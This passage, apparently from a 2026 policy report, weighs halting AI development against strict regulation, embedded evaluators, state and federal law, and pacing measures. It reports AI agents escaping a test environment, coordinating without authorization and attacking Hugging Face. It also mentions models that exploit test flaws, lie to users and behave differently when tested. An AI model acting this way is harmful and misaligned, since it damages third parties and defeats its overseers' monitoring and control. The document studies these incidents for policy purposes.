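This premise also has the least direct evidence, since nobody has seen such a failure. Scher and colleagues reason that a model capable enough to take power from people could also stop them from correcting it. They expect humanity to survive most of the other dangers they discuss, including wars and economic upheaval.

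Those calling for a halt cite experts, many of whom put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and argue that governments do not accept anything close to that risk in other areas. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the non-profits quote the heads of the companies they are suing, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. They also cite a November 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

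These figures are opinions, even if well informed, and an executive may gain from making a product sound powerful. A warning in a filing to investors is harder to explain as marketing, though companies also list remote risks in these filings to protect themselves from lawsuits. It is reasonable to take the danger seriously on this evidence, but not to treat 10 or 25 percent as a measurement.

The evidence that testing lags behind capability is much better. Nobody can read a model's parameters well enough to say with certainty why it made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. Scher and colleagues point out that users could still trick the models of 2025 into giving answers their developers had tried to prevent. The models also exploited flaws in their tests and lied to users. More serious incidents followed in 2026.

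The difficulty of predicting danger matters most in choosing between a halt and strict regulation. If tests could reliably show that the next model would be dangerous, a regulator could let development continue and stop it just in time. Scher and colleagues think that no such tests exist and that stopping too late would be much worse than stopping too early. Once someone had trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control the computers that could run a copy as well as training, which would be far more intrusive than controlling training alone.

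The premise that AI speeds up its own development can mean that AI helps engineers, which it certainly does. By 2025, some large technology companies said that it was writing a substantial share of their code. The premise can also mean full recursive self-improvement, a more worrying possibility that could produce much stronger models within months. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Even 2033 leaves little time to negotiate a treaty and find the world's AI chips, so the premise supports an early start whichever expert is right.

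The premises do not establish where the limit should be. If nobody knows where danger begins, even 10^24 operations might be unsafe. The MIRI authors chose a low limit because they think setting it too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low. Someone who thinks permanent catastrophe is very unlikely could accept the rest of the argument and still find their limit far too strict.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

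In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over six days, and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorized, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI research institute METR. Two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the investigation. Before the report, people believed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face.

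The incident is strong evidence that a leading company could not reliably monitor its own models. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. The attack also happened during testing, before any rule on release would have applied. The agents were trying to pass a common hacking test, which gives no reason to suspect a plan to seize power. But hundreds of them cooperated to break into another company's systems to do so.

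California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, draws a different lesson from the attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, he dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He accuses OpenAI of removing safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and testing them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, competent regulation might have prevented the attack without a halt.

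Bonta explains the agents' escape better than their behavior afterward. A more secure environment would have contained them without changing their behavior. Developers would then have to build a secure enough environment for each more capable model, which is hard to promise when they cannot predict what that model will be able to do.

The incident is weaker evidence for permanent failure, because the attack ended and Hugging Face recovered. In an essay quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), which he thinks could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could probably recover even from that disaster, and Amodei uses the example to argue for pacing rather than a halt.

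After Florida asked for a court order in September, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards, Claims Journal reports.

The non-profits' complaint describes other attacks and mishaps in 2026. Agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. None did lasting large-scale damage, but they make it harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's isolated mistake.

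### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the view of AI behind most calls for a halt. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control.

Their argument depends on the difference between inventing something and using it. Researchers improve a model, then companies build products with it, and then customers reorganize their work around those products. The last step is usually slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and working methods. If AI spreads at a similar speed, governments will have time to notice harm and respond.

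Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A very capable model can do little damage without access to money, machines or other people's computers, and people can limit that access. They therefore prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent damage, withstand it and recover. Hospitals and power companies can strengthen their computer security whichever model an attacker uses. They think restricting AI to a few approved developers could make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those developers' systems.

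This objection mainly disputes the premises that failure would be permanent and that there isn't enough time. If AI's effects arrive slowly and people can undo most of them, uncertainty is a reason to gather evidence and keep options open.

The incidents of 2026 exposed a gap in this argument. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's computers from inside a laboratory, before anyone had bought a product or reorganized work around it. Slow adoption gives little protection against that kind of harm. The agents also obtained this access without anyone granting it, so developers cannot assume that a model will have only the power people choose to give it.

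Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary security measures would have stopped the agents, and that Hugging Face's recovery shows resilience. But defenders also have to keep up with models that improve quickly. Bonta's complaint describes OpenAI's models as able to find unknown weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks on their own. Scher and colleagues accept that defenders may eventually secure all critical systems, but they expect a dangerous period first, because attackers could use a new model before defenders had finished. They also doubt that an adequate defense against some biological weapons is practical.

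*AI as Normal Technology* is still a good guide to how quickly offices and factories change. It is less convincing as an answer to the safety argument, which concerns what a model could do in its developer's own laboratory. But it does show that advocates of a halt can't base their case on rapid progress alone. They must also identify a harm that would spread faster than people could respond and that people could not later repair.

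### Jobs, energy and consent

The other grounds for a halt do not depend on superintelligence, and each calls for a different kind of restriction.

A ban on training stronger AI models would limit how many more jobs AI could do, but companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already have. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), fears that self-driving trucks will take his job. The MIRI treaty would not help him, because it exempts self-driving vehicles. People who worry mainly about jobs have more reason to want limits on how employers use AI, or a share of the profits for workers. The data center bill at least makes those aims a condition for resuming construction.

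Concern about energy justifies halting data center construction. Sanders cites a Meta data center in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans. A data center draws power whether it is training a dangerous model or answering homework questions, so concern about energy gives no reason to regulate the two differently. The halt could also end once companies paid for enough clean power to avoid raising electricity bills, and they could then train superintelligence even if alignment had made no progress.

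Democratic consent is a separate ground for a halt. Sanders says that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." On this view, even a safe superintelligence would need public approval, and a public that understood the risk could choose to accept it. The 2025 statement combines these grounds by requiring both scientific consensus and public support.

Its organizers do not settle whose consent would count. The data center bill gives a veto to the communities around each site, though superintelligence would affect people everywhere. The MIRI treaty is hardly democratic, since it puts the United States and China in charge of a council that other countries could join later. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty the decision might rest with one to ten people at a private company.

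### What the public and AI researchers think

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but support for a halt depends on how pollsters describe it. In late September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development in the United States. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 percent chose "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share who thought development was too fast was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

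This question measures unease without mentioning a remedy, so someone who answered "too fast" might want a small delay or a permanent ban. In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same about promoting innovation.

Polls that mention a remedy have produced different results:

- The organizers of the Statement on Superintelligence found 64 percent agreement with its prohibition, which would last until both scientists and the public were satisfied. Only 5 percent supported the status quo, according to Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.
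- Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill that combines a pause with a permanent ban.
- In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

These results are less contradictory than they look. The 2025 statement concerns only superintelligence and includes a condition for lifting the prohibition, so people can agree with it and still want other AI development to continue. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once a regulator was ready, so some supporters may see it as a slowdown. The bill also contains a ban, and a single figure for the whole bill cannot show which part people liked. The polls are good evidence that most Americans want more restraint, but not that most would accept a decades-long halt with limits on research and on owning computer chips.

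Evidence about AI researchers is older. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked to assume that AI would one day outperform humans at all tasks, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Serious concern was therefore common among researchers at the time, though a majority gave a lower figure. The survey does not show how many of them wanted a halt, since a researcher who sees a 10 percent risk might prefer strict regulation or more spending on alignment.

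## What would strict regulation require instead?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers get them wrong. He wants strict regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft, including a power to block or reverse a model's release. Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June.

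### One model through the process

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency would review these thresholds at least annually. A start-up that found a cheap way to train an equally dangerous model would not be covered. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense.

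The company would then test the model for four dangers: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. At this stage the company itself would choose the tests and estimate how much risk remains after its safeguards. It would publish the results in a system card (a document that accompanies a release) and in a risk report every six months. The report would also have to cover models that only the company's own staff use, if those are substantially riskier than the ones on sale.

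An independent evaluator would check this work by reading the unredacted risk report, using the company's most capable models and asking the company questions. It would then publish a review of whether the evidence supports the company's conclusions and whether the redactions were justified.

Separate rules would cover security, because a thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without safeguards. The company would have to test its defenses against outsiders and its own staff, and tell the agency what kinds of weaknesses it found and whether it had fixed them.

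The agency could intervene for any of four reasons:

- The company has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The company or the evaluator has found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then fine the company, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests ways to limit this power. The agency might have to sue and convince a judge, with temporary orders available when danger was imminent, and it might not be allowed to act on its own assessment of the risk. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts Anthropic's plan with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a release.

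The aviation comparison makes Anthropic's plan sound stricter than it is. An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Under the plan, the company could release its model without approval, and the agency would have to find a violation to stop it.

After release, the company would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. These incidents are theft of the parameters, a catastrophe, a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it might have depended on whether the agents had deceived the company. A recall is practical if the model runs only on the company's computers, because the company can cut off access, but it would achieve little once the parameters were public.

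### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. These tests also reveal little about how well a company monitors its own agents, and some models can tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) had warned in May that, without deeper access, governments might soon be unable to verify safety claims about loss of control.

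In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. They would follow a model through training, check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. He cited bank supervision as a precedent. Government examiners work inside large American banks year-round, reading confidential records and questioning staff. The bank cannot send them away, and their agency can order it to fix any serious weakness they find.

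Even that system can fail. The Federal Reserve's review of the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank found that supervisors had noticed several of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough.

AI evaluators have much less power than bank examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, so readers know that important evidence is missing but cannot judge it.

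Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff and any authority it has lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good objections to a voluntary arrangement, but a law could meet the most serious of them by making access compulsory and barring the company from dismissing its evaluators.

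Embedded evaluators would still need rules. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising an alarm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific claims, which is much easier than judging whether the company is "safe". For example, if a company said that it monitored all its agents, evaluators could disprove the claim by finding one unmonitored agent.

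It is also unclear who should pay evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding them and no standard for what they may see. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to Anthropic's proposal. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, try to provoke dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, ask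 the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The delays the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and left these duties in place.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Both laws cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so they would not cover the hypothetical model above. Neither law lets the state block a release. Anthropic's summary of its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says its framework would add regular risk reports and independent evaluation to these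 requirements.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state and foreign rules up to June 2026. The strictest state bills had failed, and the bills that became law resembled what companies were already doing. These laws make it harder for a company to abandon its safety practices but do little to raise the standard. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI rules in other states and countries.

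Congress has passed no comparable law, but the federal government has already forced a company to withdraw a model. In June 2026 officials ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees. According to GARP, an association of risk managers, Anthropic said that it therefore had to disable Fable 5 abruptly. The order relied on export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology and set no safety standard for models. The government can apparently act fast already, but a licensing law would add published criteria and a way to appeal.

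The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the accord calls for: internal safeguards, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

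Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the top laboratories already had many of these safeguards, which had not always worked. The accord mentions possible future laws, and its supporters disagree about how much more is needed. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

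| Rules | Binding in December 2026? | Models covered | Outside evaluation | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | No | Above 10^25 operations, from large developers | Required | Yes, possibly only through a court |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Strictest duties presumed above 10^25 | The Commission can arrange one | The Commission can ask for withdrawal and fine a company that refuses |
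| California's SB 53 | Yes | Above 10^26 | Optional | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Optional | None |
| White House accord | No | The signatories' frontier models | Promised | None |

### Should federal law override state law?

Companies that sell the same model in every state would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. A federal law could create that single set by overriding state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. The danger is that Congress might remove the only binding rules in the country and replace them with weaker ones or nothing.

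Trump has urged Congress to override state AI rules, according to *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal* (Rozen, 2026). In December 2025 he also ordered the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and most of the argument now takes place there.

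In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill that followed in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stricter than any US law now in force. Under it, the Commerce Department would license evaluators and could revoke an evaluator's license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous.

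The FRONTIER Act's threshold starts at 10^26 operations, and officials could raise it but not lower it. This is a weakness because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the computation needed to train dangerous models. Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation.

Anthropic's position is unclear. In its June framework, the company opposed any override unless the federal law was at least as strong as the framework. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing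 or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. To block a model, the Commerce Department would need a court order, and the court would have to weigh the harm to its developer. Evaluators could certify themselves. The draft would also override the California and New York laws, along with one in Illinois, and prevent states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

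Anthropic said that the draft represented its June proposals. That is partly true, since those proposals listed court enforcement as an option. But they also called for published standards for evaluators, and the draft would never let the Commerce Department set any. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised to revise the language on state laws after the criticism.

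By late November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also asked Congress to require embedded evaluators and limit the speed of AI development. His proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

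Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, writes that federal legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks a federal standard is possible but that differences among the states will remain. Overriding state laws makes sense only if the federal rules are at least as strict and officials can update them without another act of Congress.

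### Can tests show that a model is safe?

Many advocates of a halt think that strict regulation would give false comfort, because testing can reveal a danger but cannot prove that there is none. A simple calculation shows part of the problem. Suppose that evaluators run n independent trials and the model never does anything dangerous. If the true chance of a dangerous act in each trial were p, the chance of seeing none would be

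(1 − p)^n

If a model does something dangerous in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing no dangerous behavior in n trials falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 30,000 clean trials, evaluators could be fairly confident only that the true rate was below about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a model doing a million tasks a day could do something dangerous 100 times a day.

Automated testing makes millions of trials possible, so this difficulty alone would not stop a regulator. But the calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during tests, and running more tests would not correct the error.

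Aviation regulators face a similar problem. They expect a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems about once in a billion flight hours, and no manufacturer could test an airplane for that long. Engineers instead measure how often each part fails and calculate how the failures could combine. Nobody can do this for a frontier model, because nobody understands its parameters well enough to treat them as parts with known failure rates. On this point the halt advocates are right, and Amodei's comparison with airplanes does not hold.

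His comparison with drugs is stronger. Regulators approve some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials show that patients do well and because doctors can stop prescribing a drug that proves harmful. Evaluators can also show that some models are too weak to be dangerous. If experts try hard to get a model's help with a biological weapon and it cannot provide any, whether it is aligned hardly matters. This evidence is useful now, but it will disappear as models become more capable. Regulators would then have to rely on safeguards and alignment, which are much harder to test, and a mistake might be permanent.

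### Ignorance, capture and liability

Opponents of regulation doubt that officials know enough to write good rules. Amodei takes this objection seriously and associates it with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central authorities lack the information to make complicated economic decisions. Amodei says Anthropic has had the same trouble with its own voluntary policies. When the company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, he writes, those that matter very little can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

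Anthropic therefore supported only transparency laws in 2025, hoping they would produce evidence for more precise rules later. Amodei now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding regulation. The 95 percent figure is an executive's impression, but the experience behind it is a good reason to write flexible rules. It is a weaker reason to have no rules, since the companies would then make the same decisions with less outside scrutiny.

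A separate danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. Large AI companies have the most expertise, help to write the bills and can offer officials well-paid jobs. Evaluators can be captured in a similar way if they depend on developers for work. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators under Anthropic's draft to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

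People who want more regulation worry about regulatory capture too. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. Anthropic's framework contains some sensible protections. Companies could pay into a common fund instead of hiring evaluators directly, and the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies. The framework also exempts small developers, so its paperwork is unlikely to protect large companies from start-ups. A weak agency could still approve whatever the largest companies wanted to release.

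Liability would leave each company to choose its own precautions, rather than have officials set them in advance. People harmed by an AI system could sue, and a developer that had failed to take reasonable care would pay damages. The company knows most about its model, and the threat of damages would give it a reason to prevent dangers that no official has thought of.

Liability works poorly for the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay at most a tenth of the cost, so it would have too little reason to prevent the disaster. If a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Even after a smaller disaster, victims might struggle to prove whether the developer, a customer or a criminal was at fault.

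Amodei therefore wants liability as well as regulation, and says that obeying AI rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Keeping both seems right, because lawsuits could expose harm that a captured regulator had ignored, and a regulator could act before anyone was harmed.

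### When does strict regulation become a halt?

The requirements would depend on what a developer had to prove. Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have to show an imminent risk, so it would seldom block anything. The FRONTIER Act is more demanding and requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks, given the likelihood and size of each.

That sounds moderate, but the result could depend almost entirely on a guess. Suppose that an official thinks a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is

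8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000 lives,

and few products could justify that. An official who put the chance at one in a billion would expect a loss of eight lives and might well approve the same model. No existing test could show which of them was right. Two regulators could apply the same law honestly, and one would have imposed a halt.

A law requiring developers to prove safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", the phrase in the 2023 open letter, would probably stop the most capable models no matter who enforced it. Strict regulation differs from a halt only if developers can find out what evidence would be enough and can realistically produce it. If no such evidence exists, the law is a moratorium until alignment research provides it.

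## Can rules slow AI development without stopping it?

Strict regulation can stop a particular model that fails to satisfy a regulator, while pacing can slow research as a whole, even when nobody has found anything wrong with any one model. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, compares pacing to "flattening the curve" and complains that nobody knows what it would mean in practice.

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop the tools for pacing AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, responded with a list of possible rules in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). They define pacing by its effect on when AI reaches a given level of capability. By that definition, a rule's usefulness is measured by how many months it delays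 that level.

### How Dario Amodei changed his mind

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI is worth too much to them and nobody could enforce an agreement.

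By September 12 he thought a slowdown was necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him because he thought a more capable swarm could do far more damage.

He still thought the 2023 open letter had come too early. The models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from a pause. Studying their alignment, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the failures researchers need to understand, and he thought "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators, limits on the rate of progress within democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments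 where possible.

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expected great benefits from it, and he believed that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop building it if the company ever stopped believing it could be built safely.

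Over the year, Amodei changed his mind about slowing AI but not about stopping it. The events of the summer explain why he came to see more value in a slowdown, but not why it had become more practical, since his January objection about authoritarian countries applies to slowing as well as stopping. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei later answered that the United States can restrain China in other ways and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

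That answer works only if the slowdown is shorter than the lead. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. The slowdown of a year or two that he wanted in September could use up all of it, unless slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones.

### Four ways to slow down

Under one proposed rule, a company that trains a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work.

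A law that makes developers wait before using a new model internally would have to say when the wait begins, because a model changes continually during training. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), suggests that the developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of an exact version of the model. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing, but could keep training the model. A rule that also stopped training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

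A cap on research compute would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes into making AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that spends 64 percent of its compute on this capability research, 19 percent on serving customers and 4 percent on safety and other research. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. It would then move chips from capability research to customers and safety work, cutting capability research to about 20 percent of compute and raising the share for customers to 51 percent.

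Some jobs are hard to classify, since an experiment on safety can also make a model more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any such work as capability research. In a fuller version on the proposal's own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat basic logging, but they think extra checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. Waiting periods need similar audits. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could break almost any pacing rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

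A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. Suppose that a law cuts the hypothetical company's research share from 64 to 15 percent, and its total compute doubles every year. After two years its research compute would be

15% × 2 × 2 = 60% of the original total,

nearly as much as before the law. Regulators would have to keep lowering the percentage or set the cap as a fixed amount.

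Under **capability thresholds**, a company that reached a specified level of capability could not train or deploy the model until its safety and security had improved to match. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei is open to compute limits but prefers thresholds because they give companies a reason to build safer technology. A company with better safeguards could move faster under thresholds, whereas a compute cap would slow companies regardless of their safeguards.

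Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted to improve security and alignment and was not responding to an incident. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

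### How much time would these measures buy?

The AI Futures Project has a model of how AI progress would speed up as AI took over more of the research. Lifland (2026) used it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate how Amodei's proposals would affect two milestones: full automation of AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the project's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

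| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60–90 day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
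| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | Runaway self-improvement | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period buys so little because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Suppose that the newest model doubles the speed of research, and the one from two months earlier multiplies it by 1.8. Research that would have taken ten months then takes

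10 × 2 / 1.8 ≈ 11.1 months.

The delay would grow if the gap between successive models widened, which may be why the later milestones move further.

Delaying a training run has even less effect if other research continues, because researchers can keep improving their methods and the later run benefits from what they learn. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low, but still considers the training delay less important than a 14-day wait that Anthropic kept up throughout the period of rapid improvement.

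Lifland's estimates for the 60–90 day wait also depend on the generous assumption that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Unless the law counted small improvements together, a company could make many that each fell below the threshold. Lifland describes his figures as the middle of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same project's work, so they do not independently confirm his. Larsen and Dean call their one-year figure rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of their proposal.

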